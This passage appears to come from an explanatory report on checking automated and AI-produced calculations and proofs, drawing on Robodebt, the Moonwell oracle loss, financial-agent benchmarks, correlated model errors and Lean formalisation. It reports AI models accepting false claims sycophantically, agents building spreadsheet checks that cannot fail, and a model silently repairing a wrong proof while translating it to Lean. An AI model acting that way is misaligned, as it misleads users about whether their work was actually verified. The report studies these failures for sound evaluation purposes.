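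Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Under the same rule, someone on benefits all year who earns $200 every second fortnight should lose $50 in each of those fortnights, but her average of $100 a fortnight triggers no reduction.

An auditor checking the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, since 26 fortnights at $1,000 is the $26,000 in the tax record. The agency's treatment of missing values made the error worse. When someone didn't answer a letter about her income from years earlier, the agency in effect assumed she had earned the same amount every fortnight.

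People outside the agency noticed the flaw. Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he warned about the method in 2017, when he could hardly believe officials had used it. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Officials kept using the method, so better testing alone might not have stopped the scheme.

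*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and cut to zero every debt it had based wholly or partly on averaging. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement the following year, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Although the scheme used data matching and a fixed rule rather than a learned model, it is direct evidence about automated decisions because it issued debts with little or no human review of individual cases.

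### How Moonwell priced a $2,200 token at $1.12

Moonwell is another lending platform that accepts cbETH as collateral. Its loans run on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that move money automatically, and it gets prices from a component called an oracle. On 15 February 2026 a routine update changed the oracle for cbETH. Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, explains that the new oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate". One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. To get a price in dollars, the program also had to multiply by the price of ether, about $1,964 if the other two numbers are right:

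1.12 ether per cbETH × 1,964 dollars per ether = 2,200 dollars per cbETH.

Without the second factor, the oracle reported $1.12.

Suppose a borrower had put up 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and owed $10,000. The platform now valued her collateral at $11.20. If we ignore the usual bonus for liquidators, anyone could repay $11.20 of her debt and take all ten tokens. The remaining $9,988.80 she owed the platform was then unsecured. Other people borrowed cbETH. If the platform lent up to 80% of the value of collateral, $100 of collateral would have been enough to borrow about 71 tokens, worth about $157,000.

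According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an account on a platform for anonymous authors, Moonwell's monitoring detected the error and its risk manager cut the borrowing limit within four minutes. That stopped new loans, but liquidations continued because correcting the oracle required a vote and a delay that together took five days.

The post-mortem listed 1,096 liquidated tokens and $1.78 million in bad debt (loans the platform did not expect to recover). A later recovery plan put the losses of 181 borrowers at about $2.68 million. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) explains that Moonwell valued the seized tokens at $2,200 each and subtracted the debt that liquidators had repaid. At that price 1,096 tokens are worth only $2.41 million, which is less than the borrowers' reported losses, so the plan, which covered 14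 to 18 February, presumably included liquidations missing from the first count. The bad debt and the borrowers' losses shouldn't be added together, because they can overlap. In the example, Moonwell's method gives the borrower a loss of $21,988.80, but if she never repays the remaining debt, $9,988.80 of that loss falls on the platform instead.

It isn't clear whether AI caused the mistake. The change carried a note naming Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author, and OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, attributes the loss to code that Claude co-wrote. But the edits by Claude that Rekt lists don't include the price formula. They fix how the code handles certain numbers and errors, remove an unused line and tighten a test. Rekt concludes that the AI made the error, but its list doesn't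 establish this. The auditor who first drew attention to Claude's involvement later softened his claim, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Claude may still have suggested the formula, since a log of edits may omit suggestions that a programmer typed in herself.

The evidence is stronger that AI failed to catch the mistake. Claude worked on the change without flagging the mistake, and Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, reviewed all four altered files and left four comments, none about the missing factor. Human reviewers missed it too, and 99.1% of the votes cast on the update were in favour. The test that Claude had tightened required only that the price be greater than zero, so a price of $1.12 would pass.

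Other evidence also suggests that AI review is a weak safeguard for this kind of code. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested 26 AI agents on contracts with known flaws. One project had four serious flaws, two of which let an attacker manipulate prices, and only four agents found any of them. That project was especially hard, and models released since may do better.

### Checking units and plausible values

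A programmer can attach units to numbers so that the computer checks them. In the oracle, the exchange rate would have the type "ether per cbETH" and ether's price the type "dollars per ether". Multiplying them gives "dollars per cbETH", because ether cancels. If the function that values collateral accepts only "dollars per cbETH", the compiler rejects the raw exchange rate before the program can run, even if no reviewer notices the mistake.

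The check depends on correct labels. Oracles usually deliver integers without units, and a programmer who wrongly believes that a feed is in dollars will label it as dollars. The label therefore has to come from the supplier of the number, or from someone who has checked the supplier's documentation. For the Mars orbiter, each thruster file would have had to include its unit, and the navigation software would have had to compare that unit with its own. Decimals and percentages are harder to check because neither has a physical unit, so AXA Rosenberg's programmers would have had to define them as separate types.

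A plausibility range works without labels. Because one cbETH represents slightly more than one ether, a programmer might accept prices between 0.9 and 1.3 times the price of ether. With ether at $1,964, the range is $1,768 to $2,553, so the program would have rejected $1.12. A similar range would have prevented an earlier loss at Moonwell. In November 2025 an oracle reported a price of about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion, for a different token, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. An attacker began borrowing against the token within 30 seconds.

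Narrower ranges catch smaller errors but also reject more correct values, and the range itself can be wrong. Aave, a larger lending platform, capped the price of a similar token to prevent manipulation. It calculated the cap from an earlier exchange rate, stored with its date, and the growth allowed since then. Value The Markets' *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* reports that a separate rule limited how far the stored rate could rise, so the rate no longer matched its date. The cap fell below the true price, and the platform liquidated about $26 million of sound collateral.

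The damage also depends on what a program does with a value it rejects. Aave's system replaced the true price with the cap and kept liquidating. A system that paused liquidations would have protected those borrowers, but if a token's price really collapsed, the pause would leave the lender holding worthless collateral. Whoever writes the specification has to choose between those risks in advance.

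Neither kind of check would have stopped Robodebt, because averaged and actual income are both measured in dollars per fortnight, and $5,850 is a plausible debt.

### Narrow and broad specifications

"Multiply the exchange rate by the price of ether" is a narrow specification. Anyone can check whether a program meets it, and a proof assistant could verify that the program does so for every possible input. A lender wants something broader, such as the price at which it could sell the collateral if the borrower stopped paying. No single calculation can confirm that price, because it depends on how many buyers there are and how quickly the lender has to sell.

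In August 2026, an attacker manipulated the price of a token called MAMO and drained almost $9 million in deposits from Moonwell. It was the platform's fourth incident in a year (Harrison, 2026, *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*). A program can use the right formula and units and still return a manipulated price. Mathematicians face a similar problem when a proof assistant accepts a proof of a formal statement that isn't quite the theorem they meant.

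A broad specification is hard to check. If a bank asks a language model to "estimate the fair value of this collateral", two reviewers can disagree about whether the answer is right, and neither can write a test that settles it. A programmer who automates the estimate will still have to choose a formula, and may not tell anyone which assumptions it needs.

It is safer to write down the broad aim, the narrow formula and the assumptions that connect them. For Robodebt, the aim was to find what each person had been overpaid, and the formula divided total income by the number of fortnights. This assumed that people's incomes vary little from one fortnight to the next, an assumption that appears in the terms of reference for Whiteford's *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Officials could have tested it before sending any letters by taking a few hundred past recipients with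 complete payslips and calculating each debt from the payslips and again from the averages.

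## Checking calculations and derivations by language models

A language model given a sound specification can still make an arithmetic error, take an invalid step in a derivation, misread an instruction or make the wrong decision from correct numbers. It can also leave out a condition. *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank with $50 million in liquid assets that might have to pay out $45 million in a crisis. Its liquidity ratio is 111%. If a downgrade disqualifies $8 million of the assets, the ratio is only 93%, but a model that overlooks the disqualification rule will divide correctly and still report that the bank has enough liquid assets.

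### Mistakes in financial tasks

Yousefi and colleagues wrote 205 risk-management tasks with invented figures and recorded one attempt by each of eleven models at every task. An answer passed only if every required part was right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 90.2%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 88.2%.

In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had to decide whether a borrower's risk of default had crossed a monitoring threshold of 15%. It correctly calculated a probability of 13.39% after updating for new evidence, and 23.62% under stressed conditions. The threshold applied to the stressed figure, but the model compared it with 13.39% and reported no breach. Rechecking the calculations would not have revealed this error. In another task, GPT-6 Luna understated how much a lender stood to lose but still correctly decided to escalate the case.

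Some mistakes carry over into later steps. Phi-4, a smaller and older model, added a $12 million repayment to a debt instead of subtracting it, which left the balance $24 million too high. If the interest rate were 5%, the next year's interest charge would be $1.2 million too high.

Some answers failed because of a missing label or a different sign convention, and Yousefi and colleagues list several tasks whose reference answers need checking. The best model's failure rate of about 10% therefore doesn't measure how often it makes dangerous errors. The review covered only selected failures, so the cases above don't show how common each kind of failure is.

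Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, do report how common each kind is. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks in which an agent must build a financial spreadsheet from scratch. The longest would take an experienced person about 33 hours. On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, the best of some 20 agents got all the numbers right 59% of the time. Only 16% of the top agent's workbooks met the full standard, which also requires that another person can follow and reuse the spreadsheet. The researchers then looked for the cause of the errors in every attempt with wrong numbers.

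| Cause | Share of attempts with wrong numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line went unused |
| Technical or delivery failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Error in building the model | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
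| No sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

The types of error depend on the strength of the agent. Misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the erroneous attempts by the 12 Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52% among the eight weaker agents. Errors in building or delivering the model caused 13% and 47% respectively. A reviewer who only inspects formulas is therefore looking for mistakes that the best agents now seldom make.

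These percentages are shares of failed attempts, and an attempt failed if even one answer was wrong. One task has 130 questions. An agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each one right would answer all 130 correctly 27% of the time.

Real deals add another difficulty, because the documents often contradict one another. In *DeepFinance* (2026), Hahn, Shibata and colleagues gave agents 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking, each with a folder of about 19 files and an average of 84 grading criteria. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 57.6% of the criteria, though the top four models were too close to rank reliably. In one lending task, agents used the wrong earnings figure to calculate how much a company could borrow, although their arithmetic was correct.

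Suppose a lender allows debt of four times earnings, and the agent uses earnings of $10 million when the right figure is $8 million. The borrowing limit becomes $40 million instead of $32 million. A 2% fee on the full amount becomes $800,000 instead of $640,000, and yearly interest at 9% becomes $3.6 million instead of $2.88 million. A grader would mark three results wrong although the agent made one mistake, which is why Hahn and colleagues warn against counting failed criteria as separate errors. A reviewer who notices only the wrong fee might correct it and leave the loan too large.

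Agents also failed to use important facts they had found. In an acquisition task, choosing a different closing date would have lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. Several frontier models found that the buyer could choose the date but missed the saving in every attempt.

Plain arithmetic errors haven't disappeared either, at least in consumer chatbots. For *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from the Spanish securities regulator CNMV, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 stocks in Spain's main index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. Some scores were supposed to be weighted averages of two indicators but fell outside the range between them, which is impossible. In another case, a model reported a weighted score of 0.71 instead of 0.56. When challenged, models sometimes admitted an error but kept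 using the wrong value. The models improved during the ten months. The paper gives no error rates because these depend heavily on the prompt and the model.

### Proofs of false statements

A user can also introduce the mistake, for example by asking for a proof of something false. A model that accepts the mistake is called sycophantic. MathArena, a testing platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and Sofia University, measures sycophancy by altering results from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers to make them false, then asking models to prove them. A model passes if its answer identifies the statement as false or acknowledges having no proof.

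*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. GPT-5.4 failed most of the time despite its skill at proving true statements, on which it scored 95% in the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. These results date from spring 2026, and the large gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that newer models may do better.

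Results are better on easier problems. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) added false claims by a supposed expert to a set of problems, including simple word problems, and accuracy fell by only 3% on average, though by 17% for one small model. A model that can work out the answer itself is presumably less likely to accept the false claim. On harder competition problems from 2025, in the *BrokenMath* benchmark, the best model tested "proved" false statements about 29% of the time, according to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026).

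Training a model to reject more false statements may also make it reject more true ones. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, trained a small model to judge whether mathematical claims were true. On a test made up entirely of false statements, its score rose from 40% to 87%. On a balanced test of true and false statements, the trained model rejected 79% of the false statements but also 51.5% of the true ones, up from 38.5% before training.

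A model that rejects 79% of false statements and about 51.6% of true ones would be a poor filter. Given 1,000 statements, 100 of them false, it would reject 79 of the false ones and about 464 of the 900 true ones, so only about 15% of its rejections would be correct. Tests of AI checkers therefore need to include correct work.

A wrong derivation can also end in the right answer. *Theorist Toolbox* cites research in which models received credit for correct final answers reached by invalid steps. For instance, two sign errors can cancel in one case, but the formula will fail in another where only one of them matters. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven of ten problems basically right in a test of research-level proofs organised by mathematicians. *Theorist Toolbox* argues that the checker has to be something a model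 can't satisfy by agreeing with it, such as the kernel of a proof assistant.

### Checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The earlier mortgage is for $300,000 over 30 years at 6% a year. If the contract charges a twelfth of that rate, 0.5%, each month, the correct monthly payment is $1,798.65. The table lists five wrong answers a model could give and the easiest check that would find each.

| Mistake | Monthly payment | Cheapest check that finds it |
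|---|---|---|
| Using 6% as the monthly rate | $18,000.00 | Bounds and dimensions |
| Counting 359 payments instead of 360 | $1,800.44 | Limiting case |
| Swapping two digits in the result | $1,978.65 | Recomputation by ordinary code |
| Using a shortcut based on the average balance | $1,585.42 | Second method |
| Reading 6% as the yearly rate after compounding | $1,768.11 | Expert who reads the contract |

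The payment must be more than the first month's interest, $1,500, or the debt never falls. It must also be less than $2,333.33, that interest plus a 360th of the loan, because the interest shrinks as the borrower repays. A payment of $18,000 is therefore impossible, and checking the units would also show that the model had applied a yearly rate to a single month. The other four answers pass both checks. Gemini's mistake would pass too, since 13.39% and 23.62% are both possible probabilities.

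Bounds are useful only if they come from outside the calculation. Poeltl and colleagues found a workbook in which GPT-6 Astra had set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, a test that an average always passes. In a workbook by Grok 4.6, the overall warning counted only cells that showed "FAIL", so the workbook still showed "OK" if a check itself broke and gave an error message.

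A limiting case is a simple version of the problem with a known answer. With no interest, the monthly payment on the $300,000 loan should be $300,000 divided by 360, or $833.33. A formula that counts 359 payments gives $835.65, which reveals the mistake. However, a wrong formula can still give the right answer in limiting cases. The average-balance shortcut spreads the principal evenly over the months and adds the average interest. It is correct for a loan with no interest and for one repaid after one month, but its payment for the actual 30-year loan is $213 a month too low.

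The swapped digits pass both of these checks because the formula is right and the result is plausible, but running the formula again in ordinary code reveals them. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk recommend this kind of recomputation, which would have caught the score of 0.71. However, the code repeats any mistake in the formula or its inputs, so it would have confirmed the borrowing limits that agents in DeepFinance calculated from the wrong earnings.

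Ordinary code can also make the final comparison. If a program compares the stressed default probability with 15%, the language model can't substitute a different number at that step, but someone still has to give the program the right number.

One way to check an answer is to calculate it by a different method. For the mortgage, a program can track the balance month by month, adding 0.5% interest and subtracting the payment. With the correct payment, the balance is almost exactly zero after 360 months. With the $1,585.42 payment from the shortcut, the borrower still owes about $214,000. But like the mortgage code tests described earlier, a second method based on the same misreading of "6% a year" will confirm the wrong payment of $1,768.11.

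Only someone who reads the contract can find that mistake. It seems to be a realistic one, since some agents in MBABench used simple interest when they were instructed to use the Canadian method of compounding. An expert can also judge whether an assumption makes sense, which none of the quicker checks does. But the tasks in DeepFinance take a professional 27 hours on average, which is too long for experts to redo them all, and an expert who only skims the result may accept a plausible number, as the radiologists did.

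### When several models vote

Another way to check an answer is to ask several models and take the majority answer. How well this works depends on whether they make their mistakes independently.

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a borrower has breached a threshold, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models err or all three do:

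3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose half of each model's errors have a common cause, such as an ambiguous sentence that all three misread. In 5% of cases all three are wrong together. In the remaining 95%, each errs independently with probability *q*. To keep each model's total error rate at 10%, 0.05 + 0.95*q* must equal 0.10, so *q* is about 0.0526. The majority is then wrong with probability

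0.05 + 0.95 × [3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³] ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%.

The vote still helps, but it removes less than half of the errors, and adding more models hardly improves it. With 15 models, the majority would be wrong about 0.003% of the time if their errors were independent, but 5% of the time with the common cause.

Shared errors also make unanimity much weaker evidence. If the errors are independent, a unanimous answer from three models is wrong about 0.14% of the time. If half of the errors are shared, it is wrong 5.8% of the time, about 43 times as often. Agreement should be stronger evidence when the answer is a number, because independent mistakes would seldom produce the same wrong number, but a shared misreading can still produce the same one every time. In MBABench, seven agents gave a company's balance of share capital, $933.6 million, instead of the requested change in cash flow, $26.4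 million, so a vote among them would have been unanimous.

### How often models share mistakes

The newest study of shared numerical errors, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), appeared in November. It tested small language models on Fermi estimates, which are rough estimates of quantities that people can't easily look up. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

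When someone averages *n* estimates whose errors have equal variance and correlation *ρ*, the result is as precise as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent estimates. For *n* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.591, this is 1.65. Even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.591, or 1.69. Errors in the answer key explained little of the correlation. Nor were models from the same family distinguishably more alike than others, so choosing models from different families would not have helped much. Larger models may behave differently, and rough estimation isn't the same task as following a formula.

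The newest direct measurement of how often models agree when both are wrong comes from law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. The paper attributes the vote's poor performance to shared errors. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, because an equal vote counts weak models as much as strong ones.

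The 87% also covers only questions that both models miss, so it isn't the chance that two models fail together. Suppose two models each miss ten questions out of 100, five of them the same, and choose the same wrong option on four of those five. They agree on 80% of the questions they both miss. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the number of matching wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model misses, which here gives 4/15, or 27%. It also compares agreement with the level expected from the question itself, since models that have little else in common can choose the same tempting wrong option.

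Other studies find shared errors in different kinds of work:

- **Forecasting:** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people, but that range comes from an earlier study. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.
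- **Judging:** *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined language models that grade the output of other models. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company, and more accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors.
- **Science questions:** *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all missed six of 46 difficult questions. They often gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, though the sample was too small to establish how much of this was chance.

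None of these studies measures how often leading models make the same mistake in a financial calculation, but the RiskReason results give some indication. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both attempted 204 tasks. Claude failed 19 and Astra failed 24, including 14 that both failed. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared only about two. Some of the 14 tasks may have faulty reference answers, and two models can fail the same task in different ways, so this doesn't show that they would have agreed on a wrong answer.

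Comparing several models' answers is still useful for finding those that need a closer look. In the example where the three models share half their errors, they disagree on 14% of questions. If an expert settled all of those correctly, about 5% of the answers would still be wrong, because the models would have agreed on them. An organisation that sends only disagreements to an expert will never find those errors, so it also needs to check a sample of the unanimous answers.

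## Checking a proof that a computer has accepted

When the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that one formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, the basic assumptions behind its proofs. A user can still go wrong because the formal statement may not mean what she thinks it means, the proof in the paper may not be the one Lean checked, or Lean may have a bug.

### What the kernel checks

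In Lean a proof is a piece of data, and the statement determines what the data must contain. Take the statement that the square of every even number is even. Evidence that *n* is even consists of a number *k* and a proof that *n* = 2*k*. A proof of the whole statement is a recipe for turning that evidence into the same kind of evidence about *n*². Lean handles it in four steps:

1. A person or an AI writes the proof, mostly in short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify both sides of an equation.
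2. Lean runs the tactics, which build a complete proof that spells out every step.
3. The kernel goes through the complete proof. Here it finds that the recipe offers 2*k*² as half of *n*², and it checks the accompanying proof that (2*k*)² = 2 × 2*k*², rule by rule.
4. If every step fits, Lean stores the theorem, and later proofs can use it.

An AI that offered *k*² instead would have to prove that (2*k*)² = 2*k*². When *k* is 1, this becomes 4 = 2, so no proof exists, and the kernel should reject any attempt the AI writes. The tactics can be complicated and unreliable without doing harm, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

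Lean can also list the axioms that a proof uses. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three. Authors mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry". Lean normally warns them about the gap and includes it in the list.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the kernel as the only part of the process that provides mathematical certainty. Other checks must cover the translation of the original problem into a formal statement, before the kernel runs, and the reporting of the result afterwards.

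### Whether the statement means what its author intended

Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. Here, the specification gap between what people want and what they write down is the difference between an English theorem and its Lean statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) illustrates this with the extreme value theorem, which says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points, like the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. The table puts the paper's three Lean versions of the theorem into words. In each, *K* is a compact set and *f* is a continuous function on it.

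| Version | Formal statement | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| A | If *K* is not empty, some *x* in *K* has *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*y*) for every *y* in *K* | Yes |
| B | Some *x* in *K* has *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*y*) for every *y* in *K* | No, it is false when *K* is empty |
| C | If *K* is not empty, every *y* in *K* has some *x* in *K* with *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*y*) | No, it is true but trivial, since *x* can equal *y* |

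All three versions are well-formed Lean. Version B is false, so the kernel will reject any attempted proof of it, but it will accept the one-line proof of version C. A differs from C as "someone in this room is at least as tall as everyone else" differs from "for each person in this room, someone is at least as tall", which is true because each person is as tall as herself.

One way to expose the flaw in version C is to delete the compactness condition and see whether the proof still works. The conclusion of C holds even for the function *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where the set is not compact and the function has no maximum. A theorem about maxima that doesn't need compactness is probably not the intended one. The example also shows that a literal translation isn't always right. The English sentence omits the condition that the set must not be empty, which mathematicians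 take for granted, and version A is faithful because it adds that condition.

False statements like version B mostly waste time. In *AI4SLT* (2026), Zhang, Lee and Liu describe about 500 hours of supervising Claude Opus 4.5 as it wrote some 30,000 lines of Lean on the theory of machine learning. Three of the project's formal statements turned out to be false, though the AI had reviewed them several times. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve, without requiring the curve to steadily rise or fall. That fails, for example, for the curve *x*(1 − *x*) between 0 and 1, whose height at the left end is zero. A rectangle of that height has no area, but the area under the curve is 1/6.

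The paper describes such cases as successful proofs of false statements, but the agent kept reporting a "sorry", so the proofs were unfinished and the kernel hadn't accepted them. The AI's own review failed. The agent responded to each gap by proposing increasingly drastic changes to the proof, until a person found a counterexample to the statement. Zhang and his co-authors recommend that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and recheck it if a gap in the proof won't close.

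### Defects in collections of formal problems

Developers test AI provers on collections of problems written in Lean, and many of these problems contain mistranslations. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on 13 versions of five well-known collections. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and 398 of these came with a formal proof of a defect. Neither number is an error rate, because the versions overlap and one problem can trigger several warnings. Half of the proven defects were improper axioms in one collection, ProverBench, which had 199 of them. A prover can cite such an axiom instead of proving anything.

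FormalMath, the largest collection, had 141 proven defects in 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% of its problems had a proven defect. The real share of faulty problems could be much higher, because these checks don't test whether a statement matches the English version of the problem.

Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions. Natural numbers in Lean can't be negative, so subtraction stops at zero and 9 − 12 is 0. One FormalMath problem is to prove that every number of the form *a*² + 1 also has the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. This is true, because *b* can be *a* + 2. For example, if *a* is 1, then *a*² + 1 is 2, and *b* = 3 gives 9 − 12 + 5 = 2. In Lean the same calculation gives 5, and no other *b* gives 2, so the translated claim is false.

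Other faults make a problem too easy. CombiBench once had a problem about an infinite word that repeats every *N* letters. The Lean version required that the word not match itself after a shift of any smaller number of letters, including zero. Every word matches itself after a shift of zero letters, so no word can satisfy these conditions, and a prover can derive any conclusion from contradictory conditions. The developers have since corrected the problem.

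AI reviewers can help find such faults, though people have to sort through their warnings. In a test on 92 problems from four of the collections, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known defects, but only 24% of its warnings were right. A surprisingly easy proof can be a better clue. Harmonic's AI prover Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public database, because the formal version was weaker than the one he intended. People noticed the mistake only after Aristotle found a trivial proof.

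### Why an AI repairs errors without saying so

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean may have accepted a different proof from the one people read. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)².

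The claim is true, and Lean correctly accepted the new proof. But a user who sees only that Lean accepted "her" proof will conclude that her factorisation was correct.

The AI usually drafts a Lean version of the proof, submits it, and revises it until Lean accepts it. It has little reason to change a correct step, because a close translation can pass, but it has to repair or work around a wrong step, because a close translation can't. If a proof has 50 steps and two are wrong, the AI might alter a few of the 48 correct ones for convenience, but it can't keep either of the wrong ones. The AI is therefore most likely to replace the errors, which are the parts of the original proof that a reader most needs to know about.

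The model sometimes replaces correct steps. Bastounis and his co-authors gave it a valid proof of a fact about matrices, and it returned a shorter proof that skipped the original's first step, so a changed proof is not evidence that the original was wrong.

A system can be designed to report errors in a proof rather than silently repair them. LeanSide, which Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built for undergraduates in mathematics, translates a student's proof into Lean one step at a time. Next to each step, it shows its interpretation in ordinary language and marks any claims it couldn't verify. The student can then see where her argument fails and whether the system misread it. Checking for misreadings is essential because language models still do the translating.

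Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem. Someone would still have to check that the new English text matches the Lean proof, and that the original argument matches the new text.

### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers one of its million-dollar prizes for resolving the question. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in this way. It published a paper in ordinary mathematical language, together with Lean files that it described as formalisations of the paper's results.

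Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper's results with those in Lean and found that some differ. One is an estimate of how large the solution of an auxiliary equation can be, given a function *F* in the equation. To control the first *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper's estimate uses *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the Lean estimate uses *m* + 5.

The reason lies in how the two proofs add up waves. *F* repeats in two directions, so one can write it as a sum of waves, each with a frequency *k*. If the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are bounded, a wave of frequency *k* has a size of at most a constant times |*k*|^−(*m*+4). Solving the equation can multiply the wave by about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by another |*k*|^*m*. That leaves

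|*k*|^−(*m*+4) × |*k*| × |*k*|^*m* = |*k*|^−3.

In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near *r* grows in proportion to *r*. The total is therefore comparable to the sum of *r* × *r*^−3, or 1/*r*², over *r* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is finite. (With *m* + 3 derivatives it would be the sum of 1/*r*, which is infinite.) The Lean proof instead uses a ready-made result that leaves |*k*|^−4, so it needs one more derivative.

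The Lean estimate is weaker, sometimes by a lot. For the wave sin(2π × 100*y*), each derivative is about 628 times as large as the one before, so an estimate that uses an extra derivative is hundreds of times looser, ignoring the constants in the two estimates. This mismatch doesn't point to an error in the paper, because the paper's sum does converge. It doesn't undermine the Lean proof either, because *F* has derivatives of every order and the kernel checked that the weaker estimate was enough for what followed.

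The second mismatch is larger. Both proofs have to bound a term involving the difference between two solutions of the equations. The paper's bound depends on the size of that difference, whereas the Lean bound also depends on how sharply the difference varies from place to place. The arguments differ, and neither bound follows easily from the other. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment.

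Bastounis and his co-authors accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but argue that the proof in OpenAI's paper still needs ordinary peer review. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. They used GPT-6 Astra in their search and told it in their prompts that they suspected a mistranslation. Such prompts can bias a model towards reporting one, but the mismatches are visible in the published formulas. They also expect to find mistranslations in OpenAI's related proof on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but they have not examined it in the same detail. Their paper includes no reply from OpenAI.

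Someone who needs only the final theorem can rely on the Lean proof and ignore the paper's estimates, but a mathematician who uses the paper's estimate with *m* + 4 derivatives in her own work is relying on something Lean hasn't checked. The Lean versions that accompany some of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts may also leave parts of those manuscripts unchecked.

A separate dispute concerns whether OpenAI solved the right problem. The official description of the prize problem, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, allows either a proof that smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on them, or an example of a flow that breaks down, for which the solver may choose a smooth outside force. A breakdown that needed such a force would fit the official wording but leave open whether a flow can break down without one. Lean can check a proof of either statement, but it can't determine which one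 mathematicians care about.

### Could a perfect translator exist?

Bastounis and his co-authors also argue that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook that defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

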